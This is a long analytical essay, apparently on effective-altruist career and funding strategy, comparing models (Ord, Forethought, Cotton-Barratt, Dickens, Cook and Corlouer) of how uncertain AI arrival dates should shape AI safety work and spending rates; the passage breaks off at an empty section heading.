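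Ord's examples come from his own experience. In 2009, he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe had to explain to him what "AI governance" meant. Hundreds of people now work in that field, and governments compete for their advice. Ord also hesitated to write *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close, but the book had time to have an effect. He chose these successes in hindsight, so they show that slow projects can greatly multiply a person's impact, but not how often they do.

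After *The Precipice*, Ord thought it was too late for another book. He now thinks he overrated that argument, since a new book would keep 80% of its value. More generally, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

That guess implies a bigger discount than the book example. A 20% loss changes the ranking only if the second-best option was already at least 80% as good, and Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than the next. So if half of all slow plans stop being the best option, most of the discount must come from other sources, including projects that take closer to ten years than five and the extra value of direct work now, while few people are doing it.

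Ord suspects that people avoid slow projects partly because they imagine how they would feel if the projects failed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagines transformative AI arriving three and a half years into his work on a book, while the publisher is typesetting the manuscript. He would feel terrible, but the strength of his regret would be little evidence of whether the book was a good choice when he began it. By Wiblin's account, Ord thinks a five-year project could lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value and still be easily worth choosing if it would otherwise do ten times as much good.

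### What success is worth at different dates

Ord's essay is mostly about how likely each date is. Forethought's note of January 2026 is about leverage instead, and divides it into two kinds of impact:

takeover impact = reduction in the chance of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in the value of that future × chance of avoiding a takeover

Alignment research mostly aims to prevent an AI takeover. Other work addresses different risks, such as a small group using AI to seize power. The benefits of the two kinds of work multiply, so success on one problem is worth more if other people succeed on the other. For example, preventing an AI takeover achieves little if a permanent dictatorship follows.

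Forethought compares three scenarios, in which companies or governments fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies is very likely the first to do this, governments have barely adopted AI, and there are no binding international agreements on it. By 2035, AI at roughly the current level has had almost a decade to spread through the economy. The United States probably still leads, but a newer company or a government project may have overtaken today's leading companies. By 2045, China is about as likely to lead as the United States.

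Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated how good the future would be in these scenarios if there were no AI takeover. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and multiplied the chances of clearing four hurdles to reaching such a future. Mia's figure comes first in each cell.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by a tiny group | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
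| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Power going to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people reflecting well and bargaining well with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, where 1 is the best | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Mia and Will both rate the future without a takeover as most valuable in the 2035 scenario. Mia values it 29% more than in the 2027 scenario, and Will values it 54% more. Someone choosing between the two should work on the 2027 scenario if its probability, multiplied by the reduction in takeover risk they could achieve and the value of the future without a takeover, is larger than the same product for 2035. If the scenarios are equally likely, someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in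 the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by more than 1.29 points in the 2027 one on Mia's figures, or 1.54 points on Will's.

The relative probability of the two dates can easily matter more than this. The required reduction doubles to between 2.6 and 3.1 points if 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, and falls to between 0.6 and 0.8 if 2027 is twice as likely as 2035. Forecasters disagree about these odds by far more than a factor of two, so most people's choice will depend more on their forecast, and on what they can do, than on which author's estimate they use.

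The estimates are fragile. Nearly all of the advantage of 2035 comes from the last two hurdles, about values and reflection. If those figures were the same for both dates, the advantage would shrink to 4% for Mia and 6% for Will. The authors also knew least about these hurdles. Mia describes the figures as "illegible guesses", and Will felt especially unsure about reflection. There is also a small arithmetic problem, since Mia's four chances for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Using 0.16 reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75% but doesn't change the order.

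The authors at first expected later dates to look better, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, but then realised how much influence China might have by 2045. They warn that a slightly different model, or "creating these estimates on a different day", could easily have ranked 2027 first. In that case the bar for working on early arrival would fall below 1. They care more about the general point that a planner should consider how valuable success would be, as well as how likely it is.

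The authors also consider what each person has to offer, so they lean towards 2027 for experienced researchers and 2035 for funders. If AI came early, skilled people would be the main shortage, and funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well so quickly. By 2035 there would be more organisations to fund, and perhaps large numbers of AI researchers to hire. For people who want to improve a future without a takeover, the authors tentatively suggest 2045, because the world is more likely to have avoided a takeover in that scenario.

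### Other reasons to favour one date

Early arrival is more neglected, an effect that Cotton-Barratt modelled in 2015. It is also more predictable, because a researcher knows roughly which companies, politicians and kinds of model will matter in 2027 but has to guess for 2040.

A person's estimate of the danger from AI can favor work on either early or late arrival. Someone who expects AI to go well in most cases may think the remaining danger lies mainly in unusually early arrival, when the world has had no time to prepare, and so should work on that case. But a person who expects disaster in almost every case may prefer to bet on late arrival.

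Doing quick work first also keeps more options open. An engineer who has spent two years on monitoring tools can move to a slower project if AI hasn't arrived by 2029, but a doctoral student who learns in 2027 that AI is months away can't turn a half-finished thesis into a safeguard. Delaying the slower project often reduces its expected value only slightly. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next 20 years, a five-year project has a 75% chance of finishing in time if it starts now and a 65% chance if it starts in two years. The delay lowers the project's expected value by about 13%, and the researcher gets two years of quick work in return.

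Delaying work does more harm when the work compounds or has to happen in sequence. If a movement grows 25% a year, starting two years late makes it 36% smaller at every later date. Diplomats who start late still can't negotiate a treaty in a few weeks. If researchers always think AI might be two years away, they have the same reason every year to do quick work first, so they may never begin the slow work.

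Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of Ord's essay but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. In a reply that Wiblin read out in the interview, he gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance of arriving within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. On their own, those odds would only halve the value of a five-year project. Greenblatt's conclusion also rests on his view that early arrival is more dangerous, that people think more concretely about the near future, and that work for early arrival is usually still useful if AI arrives late.

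Ord agreed with almost all of this, but didn't think it applied to everyone. A theorist without a deadline might well drift into unproductive questions, but someone working their way up in government has plenty of near-term goals whatever date they have in mind. Ord also mentioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is looking for a fundamentally different approach to alignment with stronger guarantees. Ord thinks it would be a mistake for Bengio to drop this for something quicker. Governments might one day be willing to delay superintelligence, and they would have more reason to do so if someone had found a credible safe alternative by then.

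### Same forecast, different work

Two people who agree on the forecast can still be right to do different things. Suppose both give AI a 50% chance of arriving early. One is an engineer on a company's safety team, whose quick work would be worth 10 if AI arrives early. The other is a student, whose quick work would be worth only 1 in that case. Either could instead start a career in government, which would be worth 5 if AI arrives late.

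The engineer should stay put, which has an expected value of 5, compared with 2.5 for moving. The student should go into government, which has an expected value of 2.5, compared with 0.5 for quick work. The engineer should move only if the chance of early arrival falls below one in three, and the student should choose quick work only if it rises above five in six. Between those probabilities, they should make different choices.

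Career stage matters a lot because many people who worry about AI are young and will have more influence in ten years than now. Past investment matters too. Ord points out that someone who has already spent a year working towards a senior post may have an unusually good chance of getting it, unlike a newcomer with the same forecast. For these reasons, he thinks individuals needn't hedge. A government has to prepare for every plausible date, but a person who divides their time between a PhD and a monitoring tool may finish neither.

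It is harder to say how many people should do each kind of work. Ord suggests a rough method for a related problem, which is how much to work on topics that AI systems may soon handle far better than people. He assumes that the value of an extra hour on a topic is inversely proportional to the total hours everyone has already spent on it. The total hours spent on each topic should then be proportional to the chance that the work will still matter. A topic with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get half as much work as an otherwise equally important topic with no such risk, and one with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much.

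The same arithmetic applies to projects that may finish too late. If five-year projects have a 20% chance of being too late, they should get 80% as much effort as equally important projects that produce results immediately, or 44% of the total. If the chance is 80%, they should get a sixth of the total, or 100 people in a field of 600.

The best choice for the next person then depends on what everyone else is doing. If only 20 of the 600 were working on slow projects when 100 should be, one more person would do nearly six times as much good there as on quick work, even though the slow projects would probably finish too late. Someone with short timelines can therefore have a good reason to start a slow project. The method assumes that work divides smoothly, but a programme for verifying a treaty might need 50 specialists and achieve almost nothing with five.

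### If the shorter forecasts are right

Some forecasters shortened their timelines after Ord published his essay. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Lifland had moved his median for an Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, and that they had moved their medians for AI at least as good as top experts about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again in the middle of the year and felt somewhat more confident in them. Ord hadn't changed his median when he spoke to Wiblin in July, though he said he couldn't rule out a timeline of nine months. By November, Lifland and colleagues had shortened their forecasts again.

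Between March and July, by Ord's account, the late end of Kokotajlo's 80% interval moved from more than 25 years away to 14, although the interval was still very wide. This change weakens one of Ord's two reasons for a wide forecast. His other reason, that experts disagree, still holds, but anyone who relies on it has to update their forecast when the experts update theirs. A planner who gives equal weight to Ord's 20% chance of AI within five years and to another forecaster's 80% should now use 50%.

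The example of the book shows how much this matters. The table's third column gives the value the book would need if it were certain to come out in time, as a multiple of an immediate project's value. The last column covers all projects with the same lag, using Ord's method for dividing effort.

| Chance the book is too late | Value left | Advantage it needs over an immediate project | Share of effort for slow projects |
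|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 times | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times | 33% |
| 80% | 20% | 5 times | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 10 times | 9% |

If the chance that AI arrives before the book has its effect is 80% instead of 20%, the book is worth a quarter as much. Someone who accepts the top of Lifland and colleagues' range, a 65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028, could easily reach 80%, because the book wouldn't have its effect until almost four years after that date. But AI that beats top experts might take some years to reach Ord's threshold of doubling the pace of science, and a book that came out in between could still be useful.

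The alternative to a book usually takes time as well. If there is also a 50% chance that AI arrives within two years, a two-year project keeps only half its value, so the book needs to be 2.5 times as good as that project instead of five times. But if quick direct work is worth twice as much because so few people are doing it, the book again needs to be five times as good.

Ord's guess that half of slow plans stay best wouldn't hold if the chance of being too late rose from 20% to 80%. Suppose that half of the people whose best option is slow prefer it by a factor of more than two, a quarter by more than four, and an eighth by more than eight. His guess then fits a total discount of two. The higher chance of being too late makes the discount four times as large, so only about one in eight of those people should keep their plan. These would be people with exceptional opportunities, such as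 founding a field that nobody else would found. A project that does ten times as much good as the immediate alternative would still be worth twice as much after the discount.

The government career in Ord's example also becomes much less attractive. He imagines someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior post in AI policy by 2035. With his median of 2038 for transformative AI, they have a better than one in four chance of being in the post before it arrives. If there is an 80% chance that it arrives by 2035, their chance falls to one in ten, although they could do some good in junior posts first. At those odds, government is still the better choice for the student in the earlier example, with a value of 1.0 against 0.8 for the alternative, but it is much worse for the engineer, with a value of 1 against 8.

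## Two models that compare direct work with growing the field

Ord's method for dividing effort assumes that an extra hour is worth less on a topic that has already had a lot of work. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had used a similar assumption to ask whether AI safety researchers should prepare for AI to arrive early or late. He accepted that the five effects Ord described in 2014 mostly favour building capacity first, but he thought uncertainty about the arrival date was a reason to do more direct work straight away.

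If AI arrives in 50 years, many people who haven't started their careers yet will be able to work on making it safe, probably in a richer world that takes the problem more seriously. If it arrives in ten years, only people who are around now can help, so one more researcher today is a larger share of the total effort. With diminishing returns, a larger share also means a larger effect on the outcome. This neglectedness argument for working on early scenarios can hold even if early arrival is unlikely.

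Cotton-Barratt, writing in 2015, counts AI as early if it arrives within 20 years, by 2035, and as late if it arrives in the 50 years after that. He leaves out later arrivals. He chose 20 years because he thought the best strategies diverged at about that point, though he called the choice somewhat arbitrary. Someone preparing for early arrival might look for ways to give AI systems human values, and might assume a particular design so that the problem is solved in at least some cases. Persuading people to take up careers in AI safety might suit late arrival, since it could take decades to produce results.

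### Why extra work is worth less in a larger field

In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt imagines a problem with a threshold. Enough effort solves it completely, and anything less achieves nothing. Nobody knows where the threshold is, even to within a factor of ten. A simple way to represent this ignorance is to treat every doubling of effort as equally likely to reach the threshold. If the problem needs at least *x* units of effort and at most *y*, then

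chance of success with *z* units = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

Suppose a problem needs between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years raises the chance of success by about 33 percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by the same amount but takes 9,000 extra researcher-years instead of 90. The value of an extra researcher-year is proportional to 1/*z*, where *z* is the total so far. An extra researcher-year adds about 0.14 percentage points when the total is 100, and about 0.014 when the total is 1,000.

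Success depends on all the work anyone does before the deadline, including future work. If a field will do 1,000 researcher-years in any case, an extra year now raises the total to 1,001. That year turns failure into success only if the threshold for success lies between those two numbers.

Alignment may be many problems instead of one. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that a whole field will also show roughly logarithmic returns if its problems vary enormously in difficulty, the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable, and no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. He tested this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and people working on all the unsolved ones at once. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, the value of extra effort fell by a factor of 1.4, while logarithmic returns would have halved it. With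 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

The approximation is worst near the beginning and end of a field, and alignment in 2015 was arguably near its beginning. It also fails if part of the job is predictable. For example, if developers always need a certain amount of engineering to install a safeguard, effort below that amount has no chance of succeeding.

### The direct model

In Cotton-Barratt's first model, extra work today has no effect on how much work other people do. The value of early-focused work relative to late-focused work is then the product of three ratios:

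value ratio = (*p*early / *p*late) × (*n*early / *n*late) × (*R*late / *R*early).

Here *p* is the probability of the scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *R* is the total effort people will have put into it by the deadline. The ratio of the *R* terms is inverted because an extra unit of effort is worth less when the total effort is larger. The *n* term accounts for nearsightedness, since people in 2015 could guess better what would help by 2035 than what would help in 2070.

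The median estimates Cotton-Barratt collected were 0.22 for likelihood, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total effort, and their product is 3.3. By these estimates, late arrival was about four and a half times as likely as early arrival, but extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable.

When total effort *R* is uncertain, the model depends on the average of 1/*R*, not on the average of *R*. If people are equally likely to do 100 or 1,000 researcher-years of work before the deadline, the average is 550. But an extra year is worth as much as it would be if the total were certain to be about 180, because most of its value comes from the case where people do only 100.

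### The growth model

Because research can attract more researchers, Cotton-Barratt's second model instead assumes that the total work on each scenario grows exponentially, and that raising today's total by 1% also raises the total at every later date by 1%.

Suppose a field has done 100 researcher-years of work and will reach 1,000 by an early deadline or 10,000 by a late one. Somebody now adds one more year. Under the direct model, that year is 0.1% of the early total or 0.01% of the late total, so it is worth ten times as much if the deadline is early. Under the growth model, the added year grows with the field, becoming ten years by the early deadline or 100 by the late one, which is 1% of the total in both cases. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whatever the total is, so the added year is worth the same under either deadline.

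The size of the percentage increase depends on how much work people have already done, which Cotton-Barratt calls *h*:

value ratio = (*p*early / *p*late) × (*h*late / *h*early).

The median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on late scenarios as on early ones. This favors early-focused work by a factor of 3, because the same addition increases a smaller effort by a larger percentage. But early arrival is less likely, and 0.22 × 3 is only 0.66, so late-focused work comes out about one and a half times as valuable. The direct model gave the opposite answer because its factor was 15 instead of 3.

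If the other inputs stay at their median estimates, the direct model breaks even when early arrival is 0.07 times as likely as late arrival, and the growth model breaks even when it is 0.33 times as likely. If AI is certain to arrive within the 70 years, these ratios correspond to about a 6% and a 25% chance of early arrival. The median estimate of the ratio is 0.22, which corresponds to an 18% chance and falls in the range where the two models disagree.

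Comparing the models also shows when growing the field is better than doing the research. In the example, an extra year that attracts other people becomes ten years of work by the early deadline and 100 by the late one, while an extra year of direct work remains one year. The advantage of growth is therefore much larger when the deadline is late, and on Cotton-Barratt's medians it is five times as large. This fits his conclusion that late-focused work is useful mainly for attracting attention and more work, and that people doing it should optimise for that. He thought it was less clear how late-focused work compared with direct work on early scenarios.

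Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in different directions. Exponential growth that never levels off is unrealistic and favours late scenarios, while ignoring growth favours early ones. He expected the truth to lie in between and thought the results weakly supported more work on early arrival. He was more confident that neither kind of work was hundreds of times as valuable as the other. An unusually good opportunity to help with one scenario will therefore often be better than a typical one to help with the other.

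### How reliable the estimates are

All the estimates came from a handful of researchers at Cotton-Barratt's own institute.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, early to late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort by the deadline, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past work, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

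Combining the lowest estimates gives 0.12 for the direct model, and combining the highest gives about 150. For the growth model, the range is 0.17 to 17. Probably nobody held all the extreme views at once, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. He saw the disagreement as a reason to work on better estimates, since hardly anyone had tried. The researchers gave their likelihoods after a discussion, so those eight answers may be less independent than they look.

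The assumption of logarithmic returns matters about as much as the estimates. If the chance of success grew with the square root of effort instead, a tenfold increase in total effort would make an extra unit only about three times less valuable. The direct model would then give 1.04, which is almost even, and the growth model would give 0.21, because a 1% increase would be worth more in a larger field. If returns diminished faster than logarithmically, so that the same tenfold increase made an extra unit about 32 times less valuable, the models would give 10 and 2.1, both favouring early scenarios.

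As a check on the models, Cotton-Barratt also considered which scenario people would neglect if they followed their instincts. People like problems that are close and concrete, which could lead to too much work on early arrival. But they also hate looking silly, and someone who spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will very probably look silly afterwards. He guessed that the fear of embarrassment was stronger, so people would neglect early arrival. His guess was more plausible in 2015 than it is now, when people who work on AI risk commonly predict AI within a few years.

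### What shorter forecasts change

Current forecasts give early arrival a probability above the direct model's break-even point, and most also exceed the growth model's. The next table keeps the 2035 cut-off and uses the 2015 medians for every input except likelihood. Its last three columns are lower bounds because they count all the remaining probability as late arrival, apart from the 10% that Ord places more than 100 years away.

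| Forecast | Chance of arrival by 2035 | Likelihood, early to late | Direct model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | At least 25% | 0.33 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Lifland and colleagues, low end | At least 35% | 0.54 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Ord | About 40% | 0.8 | 12 | 2.4 |

The survey figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which reports the researchers' median estimates of a 25% chance by the early 2030s and 50% by 2047. The figure for Lifland and colleagues counts only arrival before 2028, so it considerably understates their chance for 2035. Ord's figure is interpolated between the 20% he gives for the next five years and the 50% he gives by 2038 in *Broad Timelines*.

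Some expert forecasts are still much longer. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that in June, LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, gave a median forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median alone doesn't determine the ratio. With the 2015 medians, the growth model would still favour early scenarios if the panel put at least a quarter of its probability before the end of 2035.

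But 2035 is now only nine years away, and few people are choosing between work that produces results before then and work that does so after. In late 2026, a five-year cut-off might be more useful. Ord gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years and a 70% chance of arrival between five and 100 years from now, so early arrival is 0.29 times as likely as late arrival. This ratio is again between the two break-even points, so if someone with Ord's forecast moves the cut-off but keeps the other medians, the two models give conflicting answers, as they did in 2015.

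They shouldn't keep the other medians, though, because the researchers who gave them were thinking about a tiny field. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the field spent $3.3 million in 2015. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists $409 million in grants during 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, or about 125 times as much. Grants aren't the same as spending, and money is a poor measure of useful research, but most AI safety work must be recent.

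The ratio of total effort depends on how far apart the two deadlines are and how fast the field grows between them. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. At those rates, a field would have done two to six times as much work by the end of 2035 as by the end of 2027, not ten times. The direct model's break-even point would then rise from 0.07 to about 0.31 at the slower rate and 0.11 at the faster one. If the field kept growing at about 60% a year, the rate implied by the jump from $3.3 million to $409 million, the ratio would be nearly 50 and the break-even point would fall to 0.014. Rapid growth therefore makes early scenarios look more neglected, if it continues.

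The balance of past work has probably shifted toward early scenarios since 2015, when the median estimate was that late scenarios had received three times as much work. Researchers have since done a great deal of work on language models, much of it for systems they expect within a few years. If early scenarios have now received twice as much work as late ones, the growth model's break-even point rises from 0.33 to 2, meaning that early arrival would have to be twice as likely as late arrival before the model favoured working on it. Shorter forecasts raise the estimated probability of early arrival, but they have also drawn people into preparing for it, so they don't strengthen the growth model's case for working on early scenarios as much as the table suggests.

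Both models also treat work on the two scenarios as separate, although a monitoring tool built for 2027 might still help in 2035. Suppose early-focused work is half as useful as late-focused work if AI arrives late, but late-focused work is no use if AI arrives early. On the 2015 medians, the growth model's result then rises from 0.66 to 1.16, which puts early-focused work ahead. Greenblatt expects transfer to be uneven in roughly this way. If both kinds of work carried over equally well to the other scenario, the gap between them would shrink, but the same kind of work would stay ahead.

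## Models of how fast to spend money on AI safety

Cotton-Barratt's ratios help a researcher decide which scenario to work on this year. A donor can also wait, since invested money can earn a return and pay for more work later. Michael Dickens, a donor who writes about when to give, built a simple model of that choice.

In the model, a fund starts with a fixed amount of money. Once a decade, its managers decide how much to spend on AI safety research and invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe, so Dickens represents both with log-normal distributions, which allow values far above the median. If AGI arrives before researchers have done enough, everyone dies. Otherwise, the outcome is worth the logarithm of the money left over. Spending early helps if AGI arrives soon. Waiting lets the investments grow, which pays for more research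 in total and leaves more money after AGI arrives.

| Median date for AGI | Best spending rate in Dickens's model |
|---|---|
| Ten years away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 2050 | 3% a year at its peak, in the decades around the median date |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines therefore justify faster spending, but only up to about 5% a year. That ceiling depends heavily on how much value the model assigns to leftover money. In an earlier version, Dickens assigned it none, and the best spending rate was much higher. Under some conditions, the best plan was to spend everything by a certain point. He changed the assumption because he worried that it made the question trivial, since a fund that can buy only safety research should obviously spend a lot on it.

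Dickens (2026) returned to the subject in May with *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, when he was deciding how quickly to give away his own savings. He assumes that his money will stop mattering after the singularity (the point at which AI transforms everything) and asks what equal sum he should give each year until then. If he knew the date and his savings earned nothing, he could give 20% of the starting sum each year for five years or about 8% for 12. But a donor who plans for five years runs out of money early if the singularity is 12 years away, and one who plans for 12 still has more than half left if it comes in five.

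### Money, research and influence

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model, in which a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year, the funder can buy research or influence and invest what remains. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is the AI safety community's control over how developers build AGI, through personal connections or policy. Demonstrations and briefings would mostly count as influence, while a fellowship for new alignment researchers would count as research.

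Call the stocks of money, research and influence *M*, *R* and *I*. The funder spends *x* a year on research and *y* on influence, measured in millions of dollars, and the rest of the money grows at a rate *r*. The stocks then change each year as follows:

change in *M* = *r* × *M* − *x* − *y*

change in *R* = *x*^*η* × *R*^*α* − *λ* × *R*

change in *I* = *c* × *y*^*η* × *I*^*α* − *λ* × *I*

The constants *η*, *α* and *λ* have different values for research and influence. Cook supplied the estimates and warned that he had sometimes spent only five minutes on one.

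| Symbol | Meaning | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *η* | How well extra spending in the same year pays off (1 would mean no diminishing returns) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| *α* | Whether having more of the stock makes the next unit cheaper (above 0) or dearer (below 0) | 0 | 0.3 |
| *λ* | Rate at which the stock loses its usefulness each year | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| *c* | What a dollar buys compared with 2015, as more people compete for influence | Not used | 0.6 in 2022, eventually 0.02 |

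Cook started *r* at 20%, roughly how fast the effective altruism community's money had grown since 2015, and had it fall towards 8.5%.

The funder's preparedness, *S*, combines the two stocks:

*S* = (*γ* × *R*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*) × *I*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*γ* is the weight on research, which Cook set at 0.6, and *ρ* measures how easily one stock can replace the other. At *ρ* = 1, a funder with plenty of research could do without influence. As *ρ* falls far below zero, the scarcer stock limits what the two can achieve together. Cook chose *ρ* = 0.3 because he thought that the problem was mainly technical but that nobody could solve it in practice without influencing developers.

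Preparedness then determines *Q*, the probability of success if AGI arrives at that moment:

*Q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*l* × (*S* − *S*₀)))

This curve is S-shaped. *S*₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and *l* sets how steeply the chance rises. Extra preparedness raises the chance of success most when it is around 50%, and very little when success is very unlikely or nearly certain.

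Finally, the funder has to allow for every possible arrival date. If *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving *t* years from now, and *δ* is a yearly discount rate, the funder maximises

*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × exp(−*δ* × *t*) d*t*

over all future dates. The discount covers other disasters that would make the work useless. Cook set it at 2% a year, so a success in 2100 counts for about a fifth as much as one in 2022. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive now, when success has a 10% chance, or in ten years, when it has a 40% chance. Then *U* is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.82, or about 0.21.

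### One year of spending

For example, suppose the funder has $4 billion, Cook's estimate for 2022, and spends $200 million on research and $200 million on influence in a year. The starting stocks of 25 units of research and 10 of influence are invented, and the calculation treats the year as a single step.

The fund earns 20%, or $800 million, and spends $400 million, which leaves $4.4 billion at the end of the year. The research money buys 200^0.3, or 4.9, new units. The old stock of 25 loses 3%, or 0.75, so the total is now 29.15. For influence, 200^0.2 is 2.9, and multiplying by 10^0.3 (about 2) and the competition factor of 0.6 gives 3.45 new units. A quarter of the old stock, 2.5 units, disappears, so the total is only 10.95 and nearly three-quarters of the new influence replaces what the funder lost.

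Preparedness rises from 17.9 to 20.4. In Cook and Corlouer's medium case, where success has a 10% chance if AGI arrives immediately and *l* is 0.1, this raises the chance of success to 12.5%. If the funder had spent nothing, both stocks would have decayed and the chance would have fallen to 8.4%. The $400 million therefore adds about four percentage points, which is more than the 2.5-point rise from the initial 10%.

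The same rise in preparedness increases the probability of success from 25% now to about 36% if alignment is easy (*l* = 0.2), but only from 4% to 4.5% if it is hard (*l* = 0.05).

The exponents also make it expensive to catch up. Spending $400 million on research in one year buys 6.0 units, but spending $200 million in each of two years buys 9.8. A funder who saves everything for the last few years before AGI will have more money but get much less for each dollar. This is the main reason steady spending does better in the model.

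### How research and influence wear out

At Cook's rates, research loses half its usefulness in about 23 years and influence loses half in under three. Influence fades because developers the community knows well may fall behind others, and because more organisations start competing. If AGI arrives in eight years, today's research will keep about 79% of its usefulness, but only 14% of today's influence will remain.

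Influence fades, which is a reason to buy it later. Two reasons to buy it early are that competition makes it more expensive over time and that a good reputation makes further influence cheaper. By Cook's figures, competition raised the price by about 7–8% a year between 2015 and 2022, while influence lost value at 25% a year, so fading had the larger effect in that period. That might change if competition eventually raises the price fiftyfold, as he expected.

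The rate for research may be too low. Cook guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. Over the 28 years from 2022 to 2050, this implies a *λ* between about 0.04 and 0.16, but he divided by 38 years. His 0.03 leaves 43% of the research useful in 2050, which is above the top of his own range. That rate could still be a fair average for a field that also does longer-lasting work, but much of today's research is about language models. A higher rate would strengthen Ord's nearsightedness argument for waiting.

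### The best spending rates

Cook and Corlouer found these average rates for 2022–2030, as a share of the fund each year:

| Median date for AGI | Alignment is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | About 25% | About 30% | About 35% |
| 2040 | About 18% | About 12% | About 8% |
| 2050 | About 15% | About 10% | About 5% |

They also give 6.5% for the last case, but the difference doesn't affect their conclusion. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year and should spend at least 5%. The best schedules divided the money roughly equally between research and influence, though different exponents could easily change that split.

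A harder alignment problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely by 2030, but for more saving if AGI is likely around 2050. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A funder who faces a hard problem starts on the flat part of the curve, where a little more preparedness hardly helps. Over decades, the fund can grow large enough to reach the steep part, but a few years is too short for that.

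These rates are far above Dickens's 5% ceiling, partly because Cook and Corlouer give no value to money left over after AGI. They also assume that the fund grows quickly at first, and assuming slower growth lowered the best spending rate. Cook has since guessed that capital probably won't be useful once superintelligence exists, and therefore favours more aggressive donating.

Choosing the right spending rate matters most when AGI is near. Compared with spending 4% a year indefinitely, the best schedule raised the discounted chance of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median and by 12% with a 2050 median. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the gain was only 1.6%. These gains are relative, so a 39% gain on a 10% chance adds about four percentage points.

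When Cook later tried many random combinations of inputs instead of relying on his best guesses, the best fixed rate was only 4–6% a year. The best two-stage schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results support spending more than funders did in 2022, but not spending a third of the fund every year.

One reader suspected the model was wrong somewhere, because funders would have to accept much worse projects to spend so much. The model assumes that an extra dollar always does some good, but funders might get a reputation for waste, or might already be paying for every project worth supporting. If so, the model overstates how quickly they should spend, at least until someone starts more good projects.

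### Spending after a warning

The rates above assume that AGI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also modeled a "fire alarm", a period in which the funder knows that AGI is close and can spend some of the remaining money quickly. When the funder had six months' warning and spent 10% of the fund in that time, the discounted chance of success rose by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the fund spent, it rose by 56%.

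Including a warning in the model raised the best spending rate before the warning, even though having savings ready for it might seem a reason to spend less. Cook and Corlouer didn't expect this, and speculated that a warning acts like extra starting money, which also raised the best rate. They concluded that people should prepare plans for a warning period and learn to recognise its start.

The 36% and 56% figures are less reliable than the table of spending rates. Philip Trammell, an economist who studies when philanthropists should give, reviewed the model and found errors large enough to make its numbers unreliable. One error concerns the warning period, when Cook expected research money to achieve less because only a few people inside a company would have the necessary access. He therefore lowered the exponent on spending from 0.3 to 0.05. If spending is $400 million a year and is measured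 in millions, this cuts the spending factor from 6.0 to 1.35. Measured in billions, as 0.4, the same change raises the factor from 0.76 to 0.96. The choice of units shouldn't affect the value of waiting. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after a warning, so this error affects the two percentages but not the table.

### When to bet on an early or late date

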